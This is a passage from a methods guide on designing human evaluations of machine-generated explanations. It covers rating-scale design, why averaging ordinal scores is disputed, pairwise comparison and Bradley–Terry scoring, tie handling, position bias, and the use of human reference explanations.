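Scales with numbered or labeled points are the most common kind. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a count in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text used them. These scales most often have five points. The main alternative is a continuous scale, a line on which the evaluator moves a pointer to any position.

Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, compared a seven-point scale with a line scored from 0 to 100. In the weather forecast experiments, 22 university staff each rated 22 texts from ten systems and from human forecasters. In the experiments on short image descriptions, such as "the small blue fan", eight linguistics students each rated 112 texts from six systems and two groups of people. Different evaluators used the two scales, and every evaluator saw equally many texts from each source. Two of the six experiments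 exactly repeated earlier ones with the same people, to test whether they would give the same scores again.

The table compares the first run on each scale. Agreement is Kendall's W, which measures how similarly evaluators rank the texts and ranges from 0 to 1. The last two columns count the pairs of sources whose scores differed significantly, out of 28 pairs for images and 55 for weather.

| Texts and attribute | Agreement, seven points | Agreement, line | Pairs told apart, seven points | Pairs told apart, line |
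|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, adequacy | 0.60 | 0.47 | 8 | 7 |
| Images, fluency | 0.64 | 0.68 | 14 | 15 |
| Weather, clarity | 0.50 | 0.49 | 24 | 25 |
| Weather, readability | 0.53 | 0.48 | 23 | 26 |

The sources' average scores correlated at 0.94 or higher between the two scales. Belz and Kow also compared the adequacy scores with how accurately other people picked out the right image from its description. The correlation was 0.91 for the seven-point scale, and 0.87 and 0.93 for the two runs with the line.

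Belz and Kow recommend wider use of the line, partly because their evaluators strongly preferred it. People dislike having to choose between two points when their judgment falls in the middle. But in these results the choice of scale hardly matters. The line distinguished one to three more pairs on three of the four attributes, while the seven-point scale had slightly higher agreement on three of the four. Individual scores were also unstable when people repeated the task, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.70. These correlations can't show which scale is more stable, because the repeat with the line used images and the repeat with seven points used weather.

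Differences between evaluators mattered more than the choice of scale. Eight students rated image descriptions from eight sources, so the effects of evaluator and source can be compared directly. On the seven-point scale, the F-ratio for fluency, which measures how far group averages differ relative to the variation within groups, was 27.4 for evaluators and 13.3 for sources. The students' average ratings differed more than the sources' did, as they would if the students had different thresholds. For the weather forecasts, the source had the larger effect, perhaps because those systems differed more.

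These texts were no longer than a sentence, and raters didn't have to follow an argument. The closest evidence for explanations comes from Huang and colleagues, who mainly wanted to test ChatGPT as an evaluator. They took 100 human-written explanations from each of three datasets: e-SNLI, LIAR-PLUS (justifications for verdicts on political claims) and Latent Hatred (explanations of why a post is implicitly hateful). Three people rated each explanation's informativeness and clarity on seven-point scales.

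Huang and colleagues also report results for two and three categories, which they created by merging the seven-point scores afterwards. In the two-category version, scores of 4 or more count as "high". Because nobody rated these 300 explanations on the shorter scales, the study can't show how people would answer a yes-or-no question, or whether they would agree more when answering one. ChatGPT matched people better with fewer categories, but there are also fewer ways to disagree on a shorter scale.

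The merged scores do show how much detail a coarse scale loses. Huang and colleagues report the weighted F1 score, a measure of accuracy, that a program would get by always guessing the most common category. If that category has a share $p$, the score is $2p^2/(1+p)$, and solving for $p$ gives these approximate shares for informativeness:

| Dataset | Largest of 2 categories | Largest of 3 | Largest of 7 |
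|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 72% | 47% | 25% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 92% | 84% | 49% |
| Latent Hatred | 97% | 82% | 45% |

Nearly all the hate-speech explanations get the same score on a two-category scale, compared with fewer than half on a seven-category scale. A study using two categories would therefore need a very large sample to find any difference between systems.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, consider two strategies reasonable. A researcher can start with a scale of five or more points and simplify it later if the systems turn out to be far apart, or start with cheap yes-or-no questions and risk having to discard the data if the difference is too small for them to detect. A yes-or-no question is the more direct way to test a claim that explanations are good enough to use, since the researcher will need a cut-off anyway and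 the evaluator is better placed to set it.

### Labels, and where scores pile up

Evaluators read the words on a scale as well as the numbers. Belz and Kow reproduce a scale from a summarization contest whose five points are "Very Poor", "Poor", "Barely Acceptable", "Good" and "Very Good". The step from "Barely Acceptable" to "Good" looks much larger than the step from "Good" to "Very Good", and an ordinary, acceptable text has no obvious place. Researchers should label every point and read through the labels to check for such gaps.

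Many people avoid the extreme points of a scale (end-aversion). If they never use 1 or 5, a five-point scale has only three usable points. Designers of continuous scales often give the ends labels more extreme than anyone is likely to choose, such as "couldn't be clearer", so that people use the whole range between them. On a numbered scale, these labels use up two points, so they suit a seven-point scale better than a five-point one.

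Raters also tend to favor the approving half of the scale, a habit called positive skew. (Statisticians call the resulting distribution negatively skewed, because its long tail is on the low side.) One remedy is to make most of the labels positive, as in "poor", "fair", "good", "very good" and "excellent".

Scores can also cluster at the top of the scale because the texts are good. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), most repetition scores were 7 out of 7 because most of the summaries repeated nothing, while coherence scores on the same scale were well spread. New labels would not have spread the repetition scores. As models improve, this will happen to more attributes, and researchers will need harder items or stricter questions. A small pilot is enough to show whether half the scores fall on one point.

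### What evaluators see first

Instructions and examples bring evaluators' thresholds closer together before rating begins. Howcroft and Rieser describe new ratings of texts used in an earlier study. The second group of evaluators received clearer definitions and more guidance, and agreed with one another more than the first group did.

Huang and colleagues saw a much larger change. They first hired Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98%, and got an alpha of 0.139. They then turned to graduate students, who saw explanations of low, moderate and high quality from each dataset and took a test on five more. To pass, they had to place at least nine of ten answers at the right level. Two of the eight failed at first, and one failed again after more training. The other seven reached an alpha of 0.721, and the 900 readings took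 30 hours and cost $450.

It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the examples, since the evaluators and their working conditions changed at the same time. The test also selected for people who shared the researchers' idea of a good explanation. High agreement after such training shows that evaluators can apply a standard consistently, but other readers may not share that standard.

### A rubric for explanations

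Galvan-Sosa and colleagues wrote a rubric, a set of defined criteria like those teachers use to mark essays. The evaluator first establishes the context: the task, the audience and the purpose of the explanation. This step matters, since one of the project's explanation writers complained that nobody had told them who the readers were.

Every criterion is a yes-or-no question, with an acceptable and an unacceptable example. The evaluator first checks whether the text states the chosen answer and gives a reason. If either is missing, the evaluation stops. Otherwise the text is at least a "commentary", which is good only if it passes on grammar, word choice, cohesion (linking words), conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. A good commentary that offers evidence becomes a "justification", which is good if the evidence is plausible. If it also contains emotional appeals or markers of the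 writer's attitude, it becomes an "argument", which is good if the writer's stance is clear.

Requiring an explanation to pass every criterion is strict. An explanation with a 95% chance of passing each of six independent criteria would pass all six only 74% of the time. A single criterion can also cause most of the failures. In practice, few explanations were bad, and the bad ones that language models wrote nearly always failed because they were not concise.

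The examples may have contributed to this. In one item, the answer is that a woman explains how to use a lawnmower and then cuts the grass. The unacceptable explanation repeats those events. The acceptable explanation is that the answer "accurately reflects the sequence of events", which is shorter but arguably explains even less.

Two experts applied the rubric to 920 explanations of 80 questions. Their average agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the individual criteria. These figures are not comparable to an alpha, because the researchers' own measure gives partial credit (67% when one evaluator chooses commentary and the other justification) and does not correct for chance. A language model that labeled 894 of the 920 texts as justifications still scored 0.831 on this measure.

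However, one expert found 221 arguments and the other 422, and their counts for all the types imply that they disagreed on at least 206 explanations, or 22%. The rubric's wording is still useful for writing a questionnaire, but its reliability is unproven. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues preferred a graded scale but used yes or no because they thought that developing a valid graded scale for explanations would need considerably more research.

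### Why the mean is disputed

Most researchers average the scores, which assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. But rating scales are ordinal, meaning the categories have an order but no known distances between them. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would record the same judgments as 1 to 5, but the means would be different.

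Syiem and Velloso report that, after nearly a century, researchers still disagree about whether the summed answers to many related questions, which Likert used, can count as a measurement with equal steps. Researchers agree much more widely that the answer to a single question cannot, and most ratings of explanations are single questions. Yet in 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso found 84 t-tests and 71 analyses of variance on ordinal data. Both tests compare means. They found only ten uses of the ordinal models they recommend. Even the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common alternative to the t-test, relies on equal steps, because it subtracts one score from another before ranking the differences.

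Defenders of the mean reply that it rarely does harm. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, an article for medical educators, endorses a review in which the methodologist Geoff Norman used real and simulated data to argue that tests based on means are generally robust on such scales. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) is consistent with this view. Experts rated three versions of an AI counselor from 1 to 5 on five outcomes, and the results pointed in the same direction when the researchers reran the analysis with ordinal models.

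But the mean can also put two systems in the wrong order, as *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) warns. Suppose the thresholds between scores on a five-point scale are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. System A's explanations have an average quality of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2, and system B's have an average of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A's mean score is then 4.44 and B's is 4.84, because A's best explanations can't score more than 5 while its worst ones still get low scores. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) gives a real example, in which the ratings of two films differ strongly in opposite directions depending on whether the analysis uses means or an ordinal model.

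An ordinal model estimates the thresholds from the data instead of assuming they are evenly spaced. The threshold model above is the most common kind, and *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, a tutorial with worked examples, covers two others. Howcroft and Rieser's version also estimates how strict each evaluator is and how hard each item is. It shifts all of an evaluator's thresholds together, so it would handle Ruth and the first version of Tomas well, but the second version of Tomas less well.

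An ordinal model may need fewer judgments than the usual linear model. Howcroft and Rieser simulated studies with 50, 100 or 500 items and 3 or 10 ratings per text, running each setting 100 times. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect a true difference, and with 50 items it did about as well as the linear model with 100. However, they generated the simulated scores with an ordinal model, which gave that model some advantage, and real evaluators' ratings may not fit it as well.

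An ordinal model's ranking is also not always the one a developer needs. In the example, the model ranks system A above system B by inferring how far A's best explanations lie above the top threshold, a distance nobody observed. About 16% of A's explanations would score below 4, compared with roughly 0.1% of B's, so someone deciding which system to release to the public might well choose B.

### Three ways to combine scores

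Evaluators' scores can be summarized by counting the acceptable ones instead of taking a mean. Suppose three evaluators score ten explanations from each of three systems, and a 4 or a 5 means the explanation is acceptable.

| System | Scores | Mean | Judgments of 4 or 5 | Explanations that all three scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 5, 5 on five explanations and 3, 3, 3 on the other five | 4.0 | 50% | 50% |
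| Y | 4, 4, 3 on all ten | 3.67 | 67% | 0% |
| Z | 4, 4, 4 on six explanations and 2, 2, 2 on the other four | 3.2 | 60% | 60% |

Each system ranks first by a different method. X has the highest mean rating because the mean gives credit for explanations that are better than they need to be. Y has the highest share of acceptable judgments, although at least one rater objects to every one of its explanations. Z has the most explanations that every rater accepts, but this measure doesn't account for how bad its failures are.

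Unanimity also depends on how many people evaluate each explanation. If each evaluator independently accepts an explanation 80% of the time, three will all accept it 51% of the time and five only 33%. A unanimous acceptance rate therefore means little without the number of evaluators, and readers can't compare rates from studies that used different numbers.

The mean or an ordinal model uses the most information when the claim is that one system explains better than another. Averages can be reliable even when individual scores are not. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, alpha was only 0.22 for coherence and 0.27 for repetition, but the systems' average scores in one half of the data correlated at 0.96 and 0.95 with those in the other half. When the claim is that explanations are good enough, the relevant figure is the share rated above a cut-off. Researchers should choose the cut-off before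 they see the scores, and publish the number of judgments in each category so that others can try a different cut-off.

### A sample questionnaire

This questionnaire covers one explanation of the job item. The acceptability question comes first so that the narrower questions can't influence its answer, and the page locks each answer before showing the next question. "Yes" is the unfavorable answer to question 4, which helps catch evaluators who click "yes" throughout.

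> **Instructions.** You will see a question, its correct answer and an explanation. Accept the answer as correct even if you would have chosen another. The explanation is for an adult who reads English well and wants to know why the answer is right.
>
> **Question:** What is the result of applying for job?
> **Answer:** being employed
> **Explanation:** Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome.
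>
> 1. Is this explanation good enough to give to that reader? *Yes / No*
>
> 2. Does it give a reason that the question and answer do not already contain? *Yes / No*
> Example of yes, for "A cat can't talk, but a cat can what?" and "meow": "Cats communicate by making sounds, and their usual sound is a meow."
> Example of no: "A cat can meow."
>
> 3. Is what it says true, as far as you know? *All of it / Some of it / None of it / I can't tell*
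>
> 4. Does it contain anything that the reader does not need? *Yes / No*
> If yes, please highlight it.
>
> 5. How well does it show why the answer is right?
> *1 Not at all / 2 Slightly / 3 Partly / 4 Mostly / 5 Completely*
>
> 6. What one change would improve it most? *(optional)*

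## Building a pairwise comparison task

Ruth and Tomas, the invented evaluators with different thresholds, never gave an explanation the same score, but they would have made the same choice between any two of the four explanations. Strictness doesn't affect a choice between two texts, so researchers don't need to correct for it. They do need to make other decisions, starting with which texts to pair.

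### Which pairs to show

With $k$ systems, the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With three systems there are 3 pairs to compare, with seven there are 21, and with 28 there are 378. At the prices Wiegreffe and colleagues paid, comparing one pair on 250 items with three evaluators costs $90, so a full comparison of seven systems would cost $1,890. Acceptability ratings for all seven would cost $210.

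Researchers can leave out some pairs, but the remaining comparisons must connect all the systems, directly or indirectly. If A is compared only with B, and C only with D, the results can't show how A compares with C. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of the statistics of paired comparison, lists this connection as a necessary condition for an overall ranking.

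Comparing every system with one fixed opponent, either a baseline or a human text, gives a connected design with the fewest possible pairs, $k-1$. But any conclusion about A and B then rests on two sets of judgments, each with its own error. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese–English translation, uses 20 fixed opponents instead of one. It compares each new system only with those 20 and reuses their results against one another every time. Its judge is a language model. With human judges, the old and new judgments would come from different groups, whose tastes may differ.

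A cyclic design arranges the texts in a circle and compares each with those at fixed distances from it. With six systems, comparing each only with its two neighbors takes 6 comparisons instead of 15. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a dataset of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, which earlier researchers ranked using 13,952 comparisons chosen this way. Comparing every pair of arguments would have taken 807,085 comparisons.

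Researchers can also use the results so far to choose the next pair. Mohankumar and Khapra (2022), in *Active Evaluation*, tested 13 such algorithms on existing human judgments of translations, summaries and other texts. The algorithms soon stop comparing systems that keep losing. Finding the best of nine Turkish–English translation systems took 19,479 judgments when pairs were chosen evenly and 2,028 with the most efficient algorithm. Across all 13 datasets, the reduction was about 80%. But these algorithms are designed to find only the best system, so they leave the order of the others uncertain. They also need results to arrive one after another, which is awkward when many evaluators work at once.

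### The question

Evaluators asked "Which explanation is better?" must each decide what "better" means. Asking them "Which explanation would be more help to someone who doesn't see why the answer is right?" at least gives them the same reader to think about.

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) tested 13 wordings of a question comparing speakers in a conversation. The test used one pair with a clear winner from each of two collections of conversations, with about 20 judgments per wording. For "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?", 69.6% of evaluators gave the most common answer. Agreement was 86.7% when evaluators were asked to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to name the more interesting one.

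With so few judgments, a gap of 17 points could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't establish which wording is best. It can still identify a confusing question with little effort. The researchers add that high agreement doesn't guarantee that evaluators understood the question as intended. When comparing explanations, for example, evaluators might all be choosing the longer text.

### One overall choice or several

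If evaluators only choose the better explanation overall, the researcher doesn't learn why they preferred it. Separate choices for each attribute give reasons, but the researcher then has to decide how much each attribute counts. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2020) used separate choices in *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths*. Their system explained why statements such as "The school was open for summer" don't make sense. Five evaluators compared its explanations with those of other systems on fluency, reasonability and informativeness, without making an overall choice.

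A newer design collects both an overall preference and preferences on specific attributes. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, compared seven systems that read text aloud in Indian languages. More than 1,900 native speakers made over 120,000 comparisons. They heard two anonymous recordings of the same sentence and chose "Model A", "Model B", "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The page locked that answer before asking the same question about six attributes, including intelligibility, expressiveness and background noise.

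The six attribute choices give some of the reasons for a rater's preference, which the overall choice alone does not record. A program given only these six choices predicted the overall choice correctly 86.1% of the time, in languages it had not been trained on. It relied most on expressiveness and intelligibility. Noise mattered less, probably because most of the systems produced little of it.

Locking the first answer stops the attributes from influencing the overall choice, but the overall choice can still influence the attribute answers. Someone who has just chosen recording A may favor A on every attribute, which would also make the overall choice easy to predict from those answers. Anand and colleagues call the attribute answers independent, which seems too strong. A researcher could test this by having a second group judge one attribute each, without making an overall choice.

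### Ties

If the task has no tie option, evaluators who see no difference must choose anyway, perhaps by length or by position on the screen. But they may use a tie option to avoid thinking about a close case. Evaluators sometimes have a preference even when two responses seem tied. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of judgments on chatbot responses, evaluators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating.

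If researchers allow ties, how they count them can change the result. The first three columns of this table show how Ji and colleagues' system did per 100 comparisons against GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The last two show its win rate when ties are dropped and when each tie counts as half a win.

| Attribute | Win | Tie | Lose | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
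| Fluency | 20 | 70 | 10 | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Reasonability | 40 | 33 | 27 | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| Informativeness | 34 | 51 | 15 | 69.4% | 59.5% |

Dropping ties makes the system's lead look larger on fluency than on reasonability, while splitting them makes it look slightly smaller. The 66.7% win rate for fluency is especially misleading by itself, since evaluators saw no difference in 70 of the 100 comparisons. Researchers should publish the counts of wins, losses and ties, as Ji and colleagues did, because readers can calculate either win rate from the counts but can't recover the counts from a win rate.

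Splitting ties also assumes that a tie is evidence of two equally good systems. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three collections of votes from a website where people put a request to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better response. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. A language model rated the difficulty and objectivity of the requests in a sample of 3,000 votes. Ties were 37% more likely than average for the easiest requests and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots in the rankings had little effect, with ties only 4% to 11% less likely even for the most unequal tenth of the pairs. Rankings that ignored ties also predicted later votes slightly better than rankings that counted them.

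Explanations may well behave the same way. If an answer has one obvious reason, two very different systems will probably both give it. A study with many such items will have many ties, and splitting those ties between the systems will make them look closer than they would on harder items.

"Both good" and "both bad" are more useful than a single tie option because they record whether the tied explanations were good or bad. If 30 of 100 comparisons end in "both bad", neither system explained those 30 items well. The two options don't show whether a poor explanation beat a worse one in the other 70, so researchers who want to know can ask a follow-up question about whether the chosen text is good enough. They also need a rule for missing text. *JP-TL-Bench*, for example, counts an empty output as a loss.

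### How much better

If participants only pick the better explanation, a slight preference is recorded the same way as an overwhelming one. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) used a comparative scale to measure the strength of each preference. Their 166 participants each saw six product reviews that a program had classified as fake or genuine. Beside each review were two explanations of the classification, one a list of reasons written by ChatGPT and the other the review itself with the influential words highlighted. Participants responded to statements such as "I am more satisfied with the explanation" on a five-point scale from "much better" for one type to "much better" for the other, with "about the same" in the middle.

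The researchers coded the answers from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favoring the written reasons. The mean was 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for mental effort. The scale records how strong a preference is, whereas a win rate doesn't and might have been nearly as high for effort as for satisfaction. But the same mean can result from a moderate preference that everyone shares or a strong one that most people have and a few reject, so researchers should report how many people chose each point.

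The statistical tests treated the 996 sets of answers as independent, although each person supplied six. This overstates the precision, but the preferences were so strong that the conclusion would hold under a stricter test. The differences between attributes are less certain. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99 once the researchers allowed for measurement error, and most of the other attributes at 0.87 or more. Participants seem to have formed one general impression and repeated it across these attributes. Only mental effort was clearly distinct, with correlations of 0.35 or less.

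Asking raters how strongly they prefer an explanation also reintroduces thresholds, because raters differ on where "slightly better" ends and "much better" begins. The direction of the preference doesn't have this problem, so researchers can use it for the main result and use the strength to check whether the wins were narrow.

### Left and right

Some people favor one side of the screen. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, evaluators preferred the second response more often, by a margin of 5.1%. The researchers suggest that the text read later made a stronger impression, but acknowledge that better models may have written more of the second responses. They could have ruled out the latter explanation by assigning positions at random.

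Randomizing positions keeps a habit of picking the text on the left from favoring either system, but the habit still pulls the win rate toward 50%. Suppose evaluators really prefer system A 70% of the time, but settle a fifth of all comparisons by picking the text on the left. If A is always on the left, its win rate is $0.8 \times 70\% + 20\% = 76\%$. If A is always on the right, it is 56%. With A on each side half the time, it is 66%, still below the true 70%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the same effect with language models as evaluators. In its median test, the order of the texts settled 40% of the items, twice the share in this example.

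Researchers can detect a model's position bias, its tendency to favor a text because of where it appears, by showing the model every pair in both orders. This works less well with people, who may remember the texts or their earlier answer. *FiRE* (2026), which presents a method for ranking translations, did not measure position bias in people for this reason. It is safer to show the two orders to different evaluators. Three evaluators can't be split evenly between two orders on a single item, so the orders have to be balanced across items.

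Once positions are random, counting how often each evaluator picks each side reveals the evaluators who most strongly favor one side. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) tests statistically for this bias in 8,000 judgments of which of two texts is harder to read, and flags only 6 of 346 evaluators, including one who chose the left text 19 times out of 22. In a set of image comparisons, one person chose the left image 96 times out of 96. Counts based on few judgments need more care, since an attentive evaluator with five judgments has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the same side every time.

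Li and colleagues also tested the whole procedure by comparing a system with itself. The results were close to 50–50, as they should be. Running this test on explanations requires two different outputs from the same system for each item.

### Hiding the source

Evaluators who know which text a machine wrote may judge the source rather than the explanation, so studies usually give explanations neutral labels. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025), participants saw "Explanation A", "Explanation B" and "Explanation C" in a new random order for each claim, and the answer options followed the same order. Naveed and colleagues could not hide which explanation was which, because one was a list and the other was colored text. The ends of their scale also named the two types.

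Even with neutral labels, an explanation's style can reveal its source. Evaluators who see a lower-case fragment from CoS-E next to a tidy sentence from GPT-3 will have a good idea which is which. Researchers can standardize capitalization, punctuation and layout, but they should report this, because the evaluators are then judging edited texts. They can also ask evaluators at the end which texts they thought were machine-written, and check whether those guesses correlate with their choices.

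### From choices to scores

If every system meets every other equally often, its overall win rate is a fair summary. In an incomplete design, a system may have a high win rate because it met weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system a score $q$ and assuming that the chance of a win depends on the difference between two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\exp(q_i)}{\exp(q_i) + \exp(q_j)}$$

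Two systems with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. This is Thurstone's idea with a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

Suppose evaluators compare three systems, with 90 judgments per pair and no ties:

| Pair | Wins for the first system | Wins the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64 | 60 |
| B against C | 64 | 60 |
| A against C | 68 | 72 |

The researcher fits the model by finding the scores that make these results most probable. At those scores, each system's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, which is 132 for A, 90 for B and 48 for C.

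It is easier to work with the strengths $s_i = \exp(q_i)$. One standard method sets them all to 1 and then repeatedly updates each one:

$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(s_i + s_j)}$$

Here $W_i$ is the system's total wins and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ and $j$ were compared. The first round gives A a strength of $132/(45+45)$, or 1.47, with 1.00 for B and 0.53 for C. After more rounds, the strengths settle in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The scores are the natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 1, which are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The model therefore gives A a 4/6 chance of beating B, which is 60 wins out of 90, and a 4/5 chance of beating C.

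The model can also include a term for position, much as sports statisticians include one for home advantage. The model can't give a finite score to a system that wins every comparison, because a higher score would always fit the results better. Researchers then need to compare that system with stronger opponents or use a version of the model that penalizes extreme scores.

Two common ways to handle ties are to give each system half a win and to use the Davidson model, which adds a term for how often ties occur. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses both. Each treats a tie as a sign that two systems are close, an assumption for which Tang and colleagues found little support. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025), Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties. In one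 simulation, though, the rankings still correlated at 0.8 with the expected order when half of the results were ties.

### Why the scores have no zero

Adding the same constant $c$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same amount:

$$\frac{\exp(q_i + c)}{\exp(q_i + c) + \exp(q_j + c)} = \frac{e^c \exp(q_i)}{e^c\,[\exp(q_i) + \exp(q_j)]} = P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

Scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 therefore fit the table exactly as well as 101.39, 100.69 and 100, or −98.61, −99.31 and −100. As on Thurstone's scale, the researcher has to fix the level by convention, usually by making the scores add up to zero or by setting one system to zero. The seven scores that Anand and colleagues report run from 805.75 to 1128.53 and average exactly 1,000, a conventional level that doesn't measure how good the recordings were.

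In the example, the table would be the same whether A writes excellent explanations, B good ones and C fair ones, or all three write nonsense and A's is the most readable. More comparisons among these systems would not show which is true. To find out whether any of the texts is good, researchers need a different kind of answer, such as "both bad" or a rating of acceptability. Using a human text as the zero point doesn't solve the problem either, unless someone has established how good that text is.

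### More than two texts at a time

An evaluator who ranks three explanations on one screen provides three pairwise comparisons by reading three texts, instead of the six needed if each pair were shown separately. Sun and colleagues used this design for explanations of why a fact-checking program was uncertain about a claim. Twelve participants ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims on helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy, consistency and overall quality. They could give two texts the same rank but were encouraged not to. The study is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

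Such rankings give the whole order of the texts, and a separate order for each criterion, but they are easy to misread. Two of the three explanations came from versions of the researchers' own method, CLUE, and the third from a baseline. For overall quality, a CLUE explanation came first 67.8% of the time and the baseline 32.5%. Random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time, because CLUE supplied two of the three texts, but the researchers present the result as a preference of about two to one. The average ranks were nearly equal, at 1.91 and 1.93 for the two CLUE versions and 1.97 for the baseline. CLUE did better on non-redundancy, with 76% of first places. Agreement on overall quality was close to zero in three of the four groups of participants, so evaluators may have had little shared preference.

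In best-worst scaling, the evaluator sees several texts, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst instead of ranking them all. With four texts, the best beats the other three and the worst loses to the middle two, so two choices settle five of the six pairs and leave only the order of the middle two unknown. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) tested the method on how positive or negative words and phrases are. With $N$ terms, $3N$ best-worst judgments were as reliable as $10N$ ratings. But explanations take longer to read than short phrases, and with four explanations of 50 words each, evaluators may have forgotten the first by the time they reach the last.

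Larger sets make this worse. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports on a 2017 contest for systems that describe restaurants, in which evaluators ranked five outputs at a time. Each ranking gives ten pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because misreading one text affects every pair that includes it. They are therefore weaker evidence than ten separate comparisons.

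### When choices go in a circle

Evaluators may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle because it gives each explanation a single score, and A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The model will still produce scores, but the scores alone won't show that they fit the data badly. Asking evaluators for rankings instead would hide the problem, since a ranking can't contain a cycle.

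To find cycles, researchers can note the majority winner of each pair and check every group of three systems (35 groups for seven systems). They don't need to search separately for longer cycles, because every longer cycle comes with a cycle of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If D also beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. If B beats D, then A, B and D form one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this for cycles of any length.

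Many cycles are noise. If three systems are equally good and chance decides each pair's majority, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle will appear 25% of the time. A cycle deserves attention only if all three majorities are clearly above half. A more general check compares the actual wins with those the model predicts. In the example above, the predictions are off by four wins for every pair. If the model were correct and the judgments independent, chance would produce a misfit at least this large about 10% of the time, so there is little reason to reject the model.

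Majority preferences can form a real cycle even when every evaluator is consistent. Suppose one evaluator ranks three explanations A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two evaluators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that many apparent inconsistencies in language models' choices come from mixing several consistent orderings in this way. Human evaluators could produce such a cycle if some value brevity, others detail, and others a familiar example.

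A cycle can also occur within one person's choices, for example, if they compare A and B on grammar but B and C on facts. To distinguish this from a cycle caused by disagreement between evaluators, some evaluators have to judge all three pairs for the same item, preferably with other items in between. If each evaluator's choices are consistent, the researcher can look for groups with different preferences and report a ranking for each. If not, the question is probably too open-ended, and separate choices on each attribute may be easier to interpret. In both cases, the researcher should publish the table of results for each pair, because a single ranking would hide the cycle.

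## Choosing and checking the gold reference

Comparing systems only with each other can't show how good any of them is, so researchers often add a human-written explanation as a fixed reference. The results then depend on how good that explanation is and what evaluators know about it.

### Three uses of a reference

In most pairwise studies, evaluators compare the machine-generated explanation with an unlabeled reference, so they have no reason to defer to the reference. But they may choose based on the most visible difference between the two texts, such as length or polish, and a sound but hastily written reference can lose because of its punctuation.

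A reference can also be a standard that evaluators see, labeled as the human explanation, while they judge other texts. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) used a reference this way in a benchmark where models explain surprising outcomes of photographed scenes. One photo shows a full pantry, and the outcome is that someone who ate from it got food poisoning. The human explanation was heat and damp. Evaluators rated how similar two other explanations were to it in logic and quality. One was also heat and damp, and the other was that much of the food was past its date. Expired food explains the poisoning just as well, but evaluators who follow the question have to rate that explanation lower because it differs from the reference.

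In that task, explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and human explanations revised by GPT-4o both averaged 3.36 out of 5 for similarity, although the revised ones should have been closer to the originals. Evaluators may have rated quality and ignored similarity, but the scores can't confirm this because the question combined the two.

The third use of a reference is as an answer key, which helps evaluators check content they don't know well. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 language models as evaluators. When choosing between two responses to a request, the models agreed with people 79.1% of the time with a reference and 73.7% without. With an older prompt that supplied references but little guidance on using them, agreement was only 74.0%. Human evaluators may respond differently, but they also need to know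 what the answer key is for.

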